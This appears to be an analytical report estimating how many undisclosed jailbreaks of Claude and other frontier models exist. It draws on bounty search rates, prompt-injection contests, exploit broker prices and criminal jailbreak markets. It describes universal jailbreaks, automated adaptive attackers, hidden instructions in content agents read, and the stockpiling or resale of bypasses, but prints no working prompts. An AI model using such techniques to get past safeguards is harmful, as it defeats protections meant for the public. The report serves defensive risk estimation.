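
At the upper limit of the find rate, 50,000 hours of search by equally skilled outsiders would produce 150 finds. The public bounty on Opus 4.8 found nothing, which is also consistent with a rate of zero, so the possible range is 0 to 150 finds. If "on the order of 1,000 hours" really means 500, the upper figure becomes 300. A bounty would need 150,000 hours with no success to lower the upper figure to one expected find, about 30 times as many hours as Anthropic's first bounty.

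The searches that did find something narrow this down. The figures marked "about" in the table are converted from the number of attempts, at 114 attempts an hour. This assumes that people worked at the same pace throughout and that an "attempt", a "query" and a "chat" are roughly equivalent.

| Target of the search | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifiers, invited participants | 4,720 | 0 | under 0.6 |
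| Public challenge, February 2025 | about 2,600 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Separate input and output classifiers | about 6,100 | 4 | 0.7 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | about 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two-stage classifiers | about 5,000 | 0 | under 0.6 |
| Production version, January 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | under 1.7 |
| Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards | 1,000 | 0 | under 3 |

The rates are surprisingly consistent. The seven searches found six universal jailbreaks in about 23,000 hours, or 0.26 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 50,000 hours of searching by outsiders would find about 13. This is a rough guide to what a bounty crowd achieves against Anthropic's classifiers, because pooling treats seven different systems as one, and six of the searches were about weapons and the last about hacking, but it is still more informative than a range of 0 to 150.

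Narrow jailbreaks are more common. The two single-task finds on Opus 4.8 amount to 2 per 1,000 hours, a rate that would yield 100 in 50,000 hours. Because this estimate is based on only two finds, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of participants, hours or successes for any of its biology bounties, so their finds per hour can't be calculated. In the one for GPT-5.5, participants looked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biology questions from a fresh chat without setting off the moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme in July. Because the agreement covers both failures and successes, the lack of published results is not evidence of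 either.

### One find in six hours

According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. The institute's attack on Fable 5 two months later lacked this depth.

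One find in six hours is a rate of 167 per 1,000 hours. That is about 55 times the upper limit of 3 per 1,000 hours that the rule of three gives for the Opus 4.8 bounty, and more than 600 times the pooled rate. Over 50,000 hours, that rate would give more than 8,000 universal jailbreaks of one model. That total is not credible, because the findable techniques would run out or OpenAI would change its safeguards long before then.

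The targets differ, and OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5 may have been weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI updated them several times after the jailbreak was found, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

A single find is also a poor basis for estimating a rate. If a team finds its first jailbreak after six hours, the 95% interval for its underlying rate runs from about 4 to 615 per 1,000 hours, and the lower end is barely above the bounty's limit. The six hours may also be clock time for a team of several people, in which case the total hours worked would be several times higher.

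It also excludes the time spent building tools. In February 2026 the institute had published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that improves an attack step by step using only the target system's responses. CNAS credits the method with making jailbreaks easier to find again, but does not say whether the institute used it on GPT-5.5. However, Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying the same method on Fable-like safeguards, and got some answers to single questions but no universal jailbreak.

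But luck can't be the main explanation, because the UK AI Security Institute keeps succeeding, including with GPT-5.6, according to Penligent. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Xander Davies reports that the team broke every system it had tested. Some models took 10 minutes to break, while others released about six months later took 7 hours. Attacks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

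A measured rate therefore goes out of date quickly, and the rate for one topic is a bad guide to the rate for another. Even seven hours is far less than the 1,500 hours bounty participants needed per universal jailbreak of Anthropic's older classifiers.

Both sets of results can be right if very few people have the experts' skill. Suppose that 1% of outside hours come from experts who find a universal jailbreak every six hours, and everyone else finds none. In 50,000 outside hours, the experts would work 500 hours and make about 83 finds. A 1,000-hour bounty with the same mix of people would include ten expert hours and would find nothing about 19% of the time. If the experts skipped the bounty, it would find nothing however long it ran, but they would still make the 83 finds.

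### Who makes the finds

Gray Swan's contests give the best public data on how finds are distributed among participants. Most of these contests concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. In a jailbreak, the user is the one trying to get past the safeguards, but the skills and the search are similar.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long contest in March and April 2025 that included both direct attacks through chat and hidden instructions. Almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. In the later contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

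If people made attempts as quickly as in Anthropic's bounties, a success rate of about 3% would mean three or four successes an hour, compared with one universal jailbreak in nearly 4,000 hours. Most of the gap comes from what each contest counts. Gray Swan's participants needed to make a model do one forbidden thing once, and the organisers removed only exact copies. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies.

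In that contest, the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes. Their attempts therefore seem to have succeeded about as often as anyone else's, and they got most of the successes mainly by trying more, though the 50 people with the most attempts may not be the same 50 who had the most successes. This suggests that hours of effort are a reasonable thing to count, at least for narrow finds.

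Individual people mattered more for broad techniques. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for near-identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios and found five such groups. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One person wrote every attack in that group, three other people each wrote one of the next three groups, and the fifth had several contributors. Four of the 464 people in the contest therefore produced most of its most reusable methods, and a similar contest without those four might have missed them.

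Such people are hard to identify in advance. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. If he is right, outsiders may be spending fewer productive hours searching for jailbreaks, even as more people use AI.

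### Whether finds run out

Software bounties suggest that later hours of search find less than earlier ones, but the step from 1,000 measured hours to 50,000 outside hours assumes that every hour is equally productive. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Finds peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, the tenth week brings 40% as many finds as the first, and a programme that runs ten times as long finds about four times as much.

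Applying the same curve to jailbreaks would lower the upper limit considerably. If 1,000 hours could produce at most three finds, 50 times as many hours could produce at most 3 × 50^0.6, or about 31, instead of 150. This only illustrates how much the assumption matters. Maillart and colleagues measured time in calendar weeks rather than hours worked, and some of the decline came from researchers leaving for newer programmes, so finds per hour may have fallen more slowly.

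Their model of an individual researcher is more useful here. After each find, the chance of another is multiplied by a constant β, which is less than one. The chances of a first, second and third find are 1, β and β², and the expected total is 1/(1 − β). If β is 0.8, a researcher would find five flaws in a bounty programme on average and then no more, however many hours remained. Maillart and colleagues also report that the number of flaws found rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers in a programme, which they take as evidence that each person searches differently. Popular programmes may also have more flaws to find, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra people were the cause.

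If jailbreak finders work the same way, 50,000 hours from 5,000 people would produce many more techniques than 50,000 hours from 25 people who had exhausted their ideas. An estimate would then need the number of people as well as the total number of outside hours.

The prompt-injection contest doesn't necessarily contradict this, even though successes rose roughly in line with attempts on every model and showed no sign of slowing over the three weeks. A person who discovers one good method can reuse it in many scenarios, and each use counts as a new success, so successes could have risen steadily even if people found very few new techniques after the first week. Dziemian and colleagues suspect this reuse is why some models' totals suddenly began to climb faster partway through.

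Contests of this kind now recur often enough to settle whether either the skill of the crowd or the supply of techniques is declining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds of Gray Swan's injection contest in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. Gray Swan would need to publish the hours spent and the number of new strategies found in each round.

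Finds can also cluster at the start because some people arrive with techniques they already have. The 11 that Hall reported from 0DIN for Fable 5 were of this kind. When someone submits an old, undisclosed technique in the first hour of a bounty, the crowd looks very fast, even though the searching took place months earlier on another model. The early rate therefore partly measures the private stock, and multiplying it by future hours would count that stock many times over.

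### Tools and rules

A person with good software finds more jailbreaks per hour of search. In its own tests, Anthropic used a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training as an automated attacker. It could continue for up to 400 turns and go back and try again whenever the target's safeguards blocked it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, but Fable 5 only 5%. Someone can run many copies of such an attacker at once, so finding jailbreaks this way could take close to zero human hours.

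*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks on a much larger scale, with hundreds of thousands of attempts to obtain 7,826 kinds of harmful output. Most attempts failed against both models. Attacks that only disguised a request's wording almost never worked. Most successes came from programs that adjusted each attempt in response to the last.

Participants in the Opus 4.8 bounty had no direct programmatic access to the model, so they could not use highly automated methods. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. A determined outsider with a paid account has fewer such limits, so the bounty's rate probably underestimates how quickly that person would find jailbreaks. But bounty participants don't have to hide. Anthropic monitors ordinary use of Fable 5 and shuts down attacks it detects, which should slow an outsider who keeps triggering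 the classifiers. In its first bounty, Anthropic also told participants which of their answers had passed, which few real attackers could judge for themselves.

### People who stay away

The rule of three applies only to people like those who took part, and the people best equipped to find jailbreaks may have stayed out. Someone who already has a valuable technique gives it up by entering, and may also object to identity checks or a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic says its verification requirements limited the number of attempts in the private Fable 5 bounty.

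A bounty can miss jailbreaks that others find. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which by the rule of three puts their rate below about 0.6 per 1,000 hours. But a footnote in the paper says that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty's result held for its participants but not for everyone. Those experts told Anthropic. If they had kept quiet, the published record would have shown no universal jailbreaks.

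## What prices reveal about supply

People who don't take part in bounty programs may sell their jailbreaks to someone else. A high price presumably means a technique is hard to find, so prices might be another way to estimate how many techniques people hold.

In a working market, an exclusive secret sells for at least what it would cost the seller to find another one, and at most what the buyer expects to gain from using it. Search times give a rough idea of the minimum for a universal jailbreak. The crowd that attacked Anthropic's older classifiers needed about 1,500 hours for each one, which comes to $150,000 at $100 an hour. An expert who needs six hours could replace one for $600 at the same rate.

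A high price suggests scarcity, because otherwise another seller would charge less. A low price is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the technique is easy to find, that few people want it, or that buyers doubt it works.

### What brokers offer for software exploits

Brokers advertise what they will pay for zero-day exploits, and they offer the most for chains, which combine several exploits to take over a device. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $9 million for a chain that takes over a phone through a text message without any action by the victim, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Its lowest payouts were $10,000, according to the announcement, which Security Affairs quotes. In 2019 its top offer was $3 million.

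An appendix to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces several brokers' public price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense's list includes:

| Exploit | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone chain, no action by the victim | $5–7 million |
| Android chain, no action by the victim | $5 million |
| Chrome chain on a phone, one click | $2–3 million |
| Remote takeover of a WordPress site | $500,000 |
| Firefox chain on a desktop computer | $300,000 |
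| Remote takeover of a Microsoft Exchange mail server | $250,000 |
| Remote takeover of a Cisco router or firewall | $100,000 |

These are offers, and nobody outside the company knows how many exploits it has bought at these prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a catalogue of price evidence, ranks brokers' lists, including the $20 million advertised by the Russian broker Operation Zero, below even journalism that relies on anonymous sources. Some lists also serve as recruitment advertising. *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* describes a company that advertises payouts of up to $7 million on its website to attract talent.

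Court papers give a few real prices. Peter Williams, an executive at the exploit maker Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components from the company and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies the buyer as Operation Zero and reports contracts for about $240,000, $500,000 and $2 million. The $2 million contract matched an offer the broker had advertised three months earlier, so at least one advertised price was genuine.

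*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) puts the average sale at about $162,000, far below the advertised $20 million. That average matches what Williams received upfront, which was $1.3 million for eight exploits. His contracts promised more than $4 million in total, or about $500,000 per exploit, with the rest due if the exploits kept working.

Williams's sales also show that a price can be far above the seller's costs. He had stolen the exploits, so each additional one cost him almost nothing to supply, but he still got a $2 million contract because the buyer couldn't easily get the same thing elsewhere.

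The price also depends on what the buyer may do with the exploit. TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative buys flaws and reports them to the software's maker. At its hacking contests, a full phone exploit wins $150,000 to $250,000, about a twentieth to a fortieth of Crowdfense's price. Crowdfense pays more because its customers can use the exploit in secret. Scarcity can't explain the gap, since phone exploits are equally rare in both markets.

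### Prices since AI made flaws cheaper to find

AI has sharply reduced the cost of finding some flaws. The security company Xint tested general-purpose models on a critical flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best model available early in 2026 failed to find it after running for 25 hours at a cost of $350. In July a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for about $4.

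Crowdfense has not changed its top prices for phone exploits in response. In May 2026, the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported that the broker was still offering up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android ones, the same as in 2024.

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek takes the long rise in brokers' prices as proof that AI has not turned discovery into a commodity. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells AI that finds flaws other tools miss, so it benefits from that conclusion. Crowdfense's offers had also already reached $9 million in 2024, well before AI models were finding serious flaws in large numbers, so the rise up to then is weak evidence about AI's effect. The better evidence is that the offers did not fall over the next two years, but this is only one broker's list, and Crowdfense may not have updated it. Brokers do sometimes cut prices when supply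 grows. Ellis reports that Zerodium reduced its offer for one type of iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million, citing oversupply.

AI has had a clearer effect at the cheap end of the market. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) draws on years spent inside a Russian criminal market, where exploits for already public flaws cost about $3,000 on average when sold individually. Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) reports that a downloadable model, given only the official description of a flaw and its patch, built working exploits for a median of $25 each. The result promotes Anyday's own service, ExploitTotal.ai, and some of the exploits may be less reliable than those criminals used to buy. Even so, few people would now pay $3,000 for an exploit they could make for $25.

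When flaws become cheaper to find, one that is still secret can also sell for less. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), head of the offensive-security firm Margin Research, coins "half-day" for an exploit that the software's maker doesn't know about but that AI models are likely to find soon. Buyers have to assume it will stop working sooner. d'Antoine expects such exploits to swing between oversupply and shortage, which would make any single price a poor guide to how many exist.

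### Separate prices for a flaw and an exploit

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* how flaws can become cheap while exploits stay expensive. "Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They argue that a suspected flaw, a confirmed flaw, proof that it does harm, a finished fix and a working exploit chain are different products with different buyers, even when all five come from the same coding mistake.

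Anthropic's work on finding flaws with AI illustrates this:

- **Suspected flaw.** One search cost under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, each cost at most $417 to $833.
- **Confirmed flaw.** Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox, and 22 described real vulnerabilities. If an expert needs half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking adds $255 to $2,545 per confirmed flaw.
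- **Crude exploit.** Several hundred attempts to attack Firefox cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits, or $2,000 each. They worked only in a test version with some protections removed.

Crowdfense offers $300,000 for a complete Firefox exploit chain, 150 times the cost of a crude exploit. Part of the difference pays for the extra work needed to defeat the browser's other defences. The rest reflects what a secret, reliable exploit is worth to the buyer.

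Pesoli and colleagues write the price of any of these products as:

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

Three researchers describe a product's price, P, as a function of its usefulness to the buyer (U), its scarcity (S), exclusivity and other operational demands (X), legal and disclosure risk (R), and the available substitutes (A). They don't specify the function or try to estimate it. Still, the formula shows why supply is hard to estimate from a price, because an analyst who knows only P can't work out S without the other four variables. All three list a security company among their affiliations, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on any company's data.

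Similarly, someone selling jailbreaks might offer a prompt that worked once, a technique that works reliably on a whole class of requests, a service that replaces techniques as they fail, or access to a chatbot that answers everything. Most published jailbreak prices are for services and access.

### What criminals charge for jailbreaks

The security company Kaspersky counted 249 offers of jailbreak prompt sets on criminal forums in 2023. In the first nine months of 2025, Group-IB tracked 251 posts about jailbreaks on such forums, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. The two totals are not comparable, because Group-IB's includes requests from would-be buyers. Neither is a count of distinct techniques, since one seller can advertise the same prompt in many places.

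The main published prices are:

| Product | Asking price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak services with reusable templates | $50–200 a month | Group-IB |
| Jailbroken chatbots | $30–200 a month | Group-IB |
| Chatbots sold under names such as WormGPT | €60–100 a month or €550 a year | The Record |
| Private setup of such a chatbot | €5,000 (about $5,790) | The Record |

Group-IB reports prices for jailbreak services in *Weaponized AI 2026*. The company sells AI red-teaming and intelligence about criminal forums, so it benefits commercially when the threat grows. *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, an article in The Record, gives prices while covering research by Cato Networks, another security vendor. The Record belongs to Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence.

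These companies have no obvious reason to misquote advertised prices, but they do have reason to treat the advertised products as if they worked. Rapid7 also sells security products, but its *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It calls the prices "indicative, not definitive" and describes many of the brands as short-lived scams or repackaged public models. Several current versions of WormGPT share no code with the original and only pass requests to ordinary commercial models.

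Individual prompts appear to be cheaper still. In ZeroFox's *Flash Report* on criminal discussions in June 2026, one forum user said that low-cost jailbreak prompts are sold on Telegram. Another person claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, but ZeroFox saw no prices. ZeroFox, which also sells threat intelligence, did not report testing any of them.

The trade in jailbroken chatbots is small. Group-IB says the ones it found had over 1,000 users in total. At $30 to $200 a month, 1,000 subscribers would pay between $360,000 and $2.4 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than half of what Crowdfense offers for a single iPhone exploit chain.

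### Why the prices don't give a count

A seller can copy a prompt without limit, so a low price per customer doesn't mean that the technique was cheap to find. To break even, a subscription service has to charge:

monthly price = cost of finding the technique / (subscribers × months it works)

A seller who put $150,000 of work into a technique could recover that by charging 1,000 subscribers $50 a month for three months. But a single service is unlikely to have that many customers, since Group-IB found little more than 1,000 across all the chatbots. A seller with 50 subscribers paying $200 a month would earn $30,000 in three months. Sellers are therefore unlikely to spend 1,500 hours on each technique, but an expert who needs six could make a good profit.

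Allodi's market shows that a cheaper product can also be rarer. Exploit kits, which bundle several exploits with the software to use them, rented for an average of $694 for three weeks. Individual exploits cost more than four times as much, yet Allodi found 26 individual packages and only six kits. Sellers could charge less for kits because they rented each one to many customers, but kits were rare because only well-established sellers were trusted enough to do this.

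Trust is a problem in any sale of secret information, because buyers can't inspect the information without learning it. Operation Zero solved this by paying Williams once it had confirmed that an exploit worked, with further instalments later. On a forum, a buyer who has tested a jailbreak prompt no longer needs to pay for it, and a seller who takes the money first may send nothing useful.

Hosted services avoid the problem by showing customers the answers but not the prompt. But every customer's request then passes through the developer's systems with the same hidden instructions attached. A Cato Networks researcher told The Record that xAI, whose Grok model powered one of these services, could in theory spot such instructions and cut off access. A technique that many people pay to use may therefore not stay secret for long.

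Fraud lowers prices even when working jailbreaks are scarce. Suppose a working jailbreak is worth $1,000 to a buyer, but only one offer in five is genuine. A buyer who can't tell the genuine offers from the fakes should pay no more than $200. Sellers who can get more than $200 by using or reporting a genuine jailbreak will then stop selling, and the share of fakes will rise. Allodi expects would-be criminals to get cheated in most criminal markets.

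The market for software exploits has the same problem. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes a $200,000 Exchange exploit whose seller cites flaws that Microsoft patched in 2021. Another seller wanted $105,000 for a takeover of WordPress sites, about a fifth of what Crowdfense offers. Someone with a working exploit might accept that price if they couldn't sell to a broker, but the exploit is at least as likely to be fake.

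An offer that never leads to a public report may be for a flaw that is still secret or for one that never existed. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports a finding by the Russian security company BI.ZONE that 77% of the zero-days on sale in criminal forums from January to October 2026 never received a public description. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, notes that BI.ZONE gives no independent confirmation of what sellers claimed, and that some deals closed in under six hours. An observer who checks a forum once a day could miss such deals.

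Prices also reflect how soon a technique will stop working. BUSBY's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, while 0DIN's tests of Claude implied average jailbreak lifetimes of about 4 to 17 weeks. A jailbreak as rare as a $5 million exploit, and as useful each week, would therefore sell for 1/90 to 1/21 as much, or roughly $56,000 to $240,000.

Downloadable models lower prices too, because criminals can use them instead of a jailbroken Claude or ChatGPT. One of the two chatbots that Cato Networks studied ran on a downloadable model from the French company Mistral, so that chatbot's price can't help us estimate how many secret jailbreaks of defended services exist. Stolen accounts and free tools compete for the same customers, and Rapid7 says people at the bottom of the market often use them.

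### Common minor jailbreaks and rare universal ones

The criminal market suggests that minor jailbreaks are plentiful, although prices are not the best evidence for this. Some people give jailbreaks away. ZeroFox found a forum user sharing a complete file and instructions for a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 the day after its release. Sellers also replace techniques quickly. Group-IB describes a template that went on sale in October and was in public sets of detection rules by December. Within weeks of that, the seller released a new version. A seller who can do this while charging at most a few hundred dollars a month is probably not short of techniques.

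Many jailbreaks can be for sale even if few are private. Sellers can repackage prompts from public forums for customers who don't know where to look, and the developer may already know about every prompt on sale. To estimate the private share, someone would have to buy a sample of the prompts, check which work on a current model, and compare those with public collections and the developer's reports.

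Prices provide almost no evidence about universal jailbreaks. Group-IB mentions "universal jailbreak instructions" on sale, but describes them as tutorials and doesn't say anyone tested them on a whole class of prohibited requests. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 by 16 June 2026. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so sellers had had little opportunity to develop anything.

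The absence of a market price is consistent with universal jailbreaks being scarce, but also with the people who have them using them privately or selling them only to buyers they trust. The low prices on forums do suggest that the people advertising there rarely have a universal jailbreak. OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, so selling one for $200 would make sense only to someone who couldn't claim the bounty or expected well over 100 customers.

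AI jailbreaks don't appear on Crowdfense's price list or Zerodium's last one, as TrendAI reproduces them. Brokers may still be interested, since Crowdfense lists some products without a price and any broker could buy a jailbreak privately. 0DIN is the closest thing to a public broker for jailbreaks. Unlike Crowdfense, it offers each report to the company that can fix the problem, so its prices don't show what a buyer would pay to keep a universal jailbreak secret.

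## A combined estimate and its error range

As of early December 2026, no developer, bounty platform, government institute or researcher appears to have published a count or estimate of privately held jailbreaks. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of Frei's figure of 85 privately known software exploits on any day in 2013. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would publish how frequent and severe each model's jailbreaks are and how long fixes take, but these statistics would leave out unreported jailbreaks.

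The closest published work is an essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, which models whether an attacker should use a secret jailbreak now or save it for a more capable model. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no number. In the model, the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every h months. Its value grows by one unit each time model capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then:

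U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

This is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ. Because h/ln 2 is the jailbreak's average lifetime, waiting benefits an attacker only if that lifetime is longer than the capability doubling time. The essay uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, or about 19 weeks. 0DIN's tests of Claude implied lifetimes of 4 to 17 weeks, so on those figures an attacker would do best to use a jailbreak immediately. If capabilities doubled every two months, a jailbreak with a 17-week lifetime would be worth saving for about eight weeks.

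Multiplying four quantities gives a rough number for the stock itself:

private stock = outside search hours per year × finds per hour × share withheld × average lifetime in years

This calculation is for Claude Fable 5 on 31 August 2026, the day before Anthropic published the system card for its successor, Fable 5.1. It distinguishes all techniques that elicit any output, however minor, that Fable 5's safeguards should block from universal techniques that defeat its biology or hacking classifiers.

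The answer would be very different for another company's model. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of mostly public jailbreak methods on each of four leading models. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard*, 63 combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak this way costs $58 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,000 for Fable 5, if one exists for that model.

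### How many people search

The searches with good records are small. HackerOne counted 339 people in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, and 464 took part in the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. At 114 attempts an hour, the pace of Anthropic's production test, people in the first group spent about eight hours each and people in the second about five. The 183 active participants in Anthropic's first classifier bounty spent longer, probably averaging between 18 and 41 hours each, based on Anthropic's range for their total hours. The rate of 114 an hour looks about right for skilled testers too, since Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours, or 88 an hour.

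Whole communities are much larger, but their membership figures don't show how many people are active. The 15,000 figure for Gray Swan comes from participation in its Discord channel. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that the number would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people engaged. Hall's claim that 0DIN has "tens of thousands of researchers" comes from a post that also promotes its products.

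No developer appears to publish how many accounts try to get past its safeguards. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic reviewed recent usage of Fable 5 and found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content. That finding covers only successes that Anthropic could detect, not the number of people who tried.

A reasonable guess from the contests is that each searcher spends ten hours a year looking for jailbreaks. The low estimate for the number of searchers is 500, about the size of one contest. The middle estimate is 5,000, a third of Gray Swan's Discord membership. The high estimate is 50,000, which takes 0DIN's claim at face value and assumes that everyone attacks the same model. At ten hours each, these give 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 hours a year.

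Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot probably aren't looking for help with biology or hacking. The calculation assumes, as a guess, that a fifth of the hours go to those topics, which gives low, middle and high values of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours. The low value is about the number of hours people had spent on the public Opus 4.8 bounty by early June.

### Finds, secrecy and lifetime

For techniques that elicit any blocked output, the low value is 2 finds per 1,000 hours, the rate of single-task jailbreaks in the Opus 4.8 bounty. The high value is 60 per 1,000 hours. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak a model outside its best-guarded topics, which is six finds an hour. The high value assumes that people that good account for 1% of outside hours and that everyone else finds nothing.

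The middle value is 10, and a recent test shows how much it depends on the counting rule. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate jailbreaks from its 74 hours with Fable 5.1. Anthropic rejected all 11, finding that one was permitted work and that the other ten relied on requests its policy allows individually. Counting the ten as separate techniques gives a rate of 135 per 1,000 hours, counting them as one shared method gives about 14, and accepting Anthropic's judgment gives zero.

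Automated attacks also make hours an imprecise measure of effort, since someone who leaves a program running overnight may spend only a few minutes of their own time. In a red-team study comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, Franco (2026) used a program to make hundreds of thousands of attempts and concluded that such models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". But those attempts used only four families of technique, so a large number of harmful outputs need not mean many new techniques.

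For universal techniques, the middle value is 0.26 per 1,000 hours, the pooled rate from seven searches of Anthropic's safeguards. The high value is 1.7, which assumes that 1% of the hours come from experts who find one every six hours, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.5. The low value, 0.03, is a guess that assumes Fable 5 is about nine times harder to break than the systems in those searches.

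Two pieces of evidence seem to support a value even lower than 0.03, but both are weak. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but it left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, which are often the most powerful. It also found none on GPT-5.6 Sol, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that somebody had used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from that model. (OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before FAR.AI's test.)

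The other evidence is Anthropic's statement of 1 September that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to turn into an attack and easy for an attacker to obtain. A universal jailbreak that one person keeps secret is hard for others to obtain, so it would probably not count as critical even if Anthropic knew about it.

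Nobody has measured what share of discovered jailbreaks people withhold, so 10%, 50% and 90% are guesses for both populations. The share may differ by topic. Anthropic accepts hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement, but takes biology jailbreaks through a bounty whose participants must be accepted and sign one.

The lifetimes are 4, 8 and 17 weeks. The shortest and longest come from the survival rates in 0DIN's tests, and 8 is roughly their geometric mean. Fable 5 had been available for only about nine weeks in total by 31 August, so the 17-week lifetime makes sense only for techniques that people had already found on earlier Claude models.

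OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, so about a fifth survived. At Anthropic's pace of releases, that survival rate would put a jailbreak's average lifetime much closer to 4 weeks than to 17. However, OpenAI knew about these jailbreaks and could train against them, which people who withhold a technique are trying to prevent.

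| Input (low / middle / high) | Any blocked output | Universal, biology or hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Outside search hours a year | 5,000 / 50,000 / 500,000 | 1,000 / 10,000 / 100,000 |
| Finds per 1,000 hours | 2 / 10 / 60 | 0.03 / 0.26 / 1.7 |
| Share withheld | 10% / 50% / 90% | 10% / 50% / 90% |
| Average lifetime in weeks | 4 / 8 / 17 | 4 / 8 / 17 |

### From finds to distinct techniques

At the middle values, the calculation for any blocked output is:

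50,000 hours × 10 per 1,000 hours = 500 finds a year

500 × 50% = 250 withheld

250 × 8/52 ≈ 38 held on an average day

For universal techniques it is:

10,000 hours × 0.26 per 1,000 hours = 2.6 finds a year

2.6 × 50% = 1.3 withheld

1.3 × 8/52 = 0.2 held on an average day

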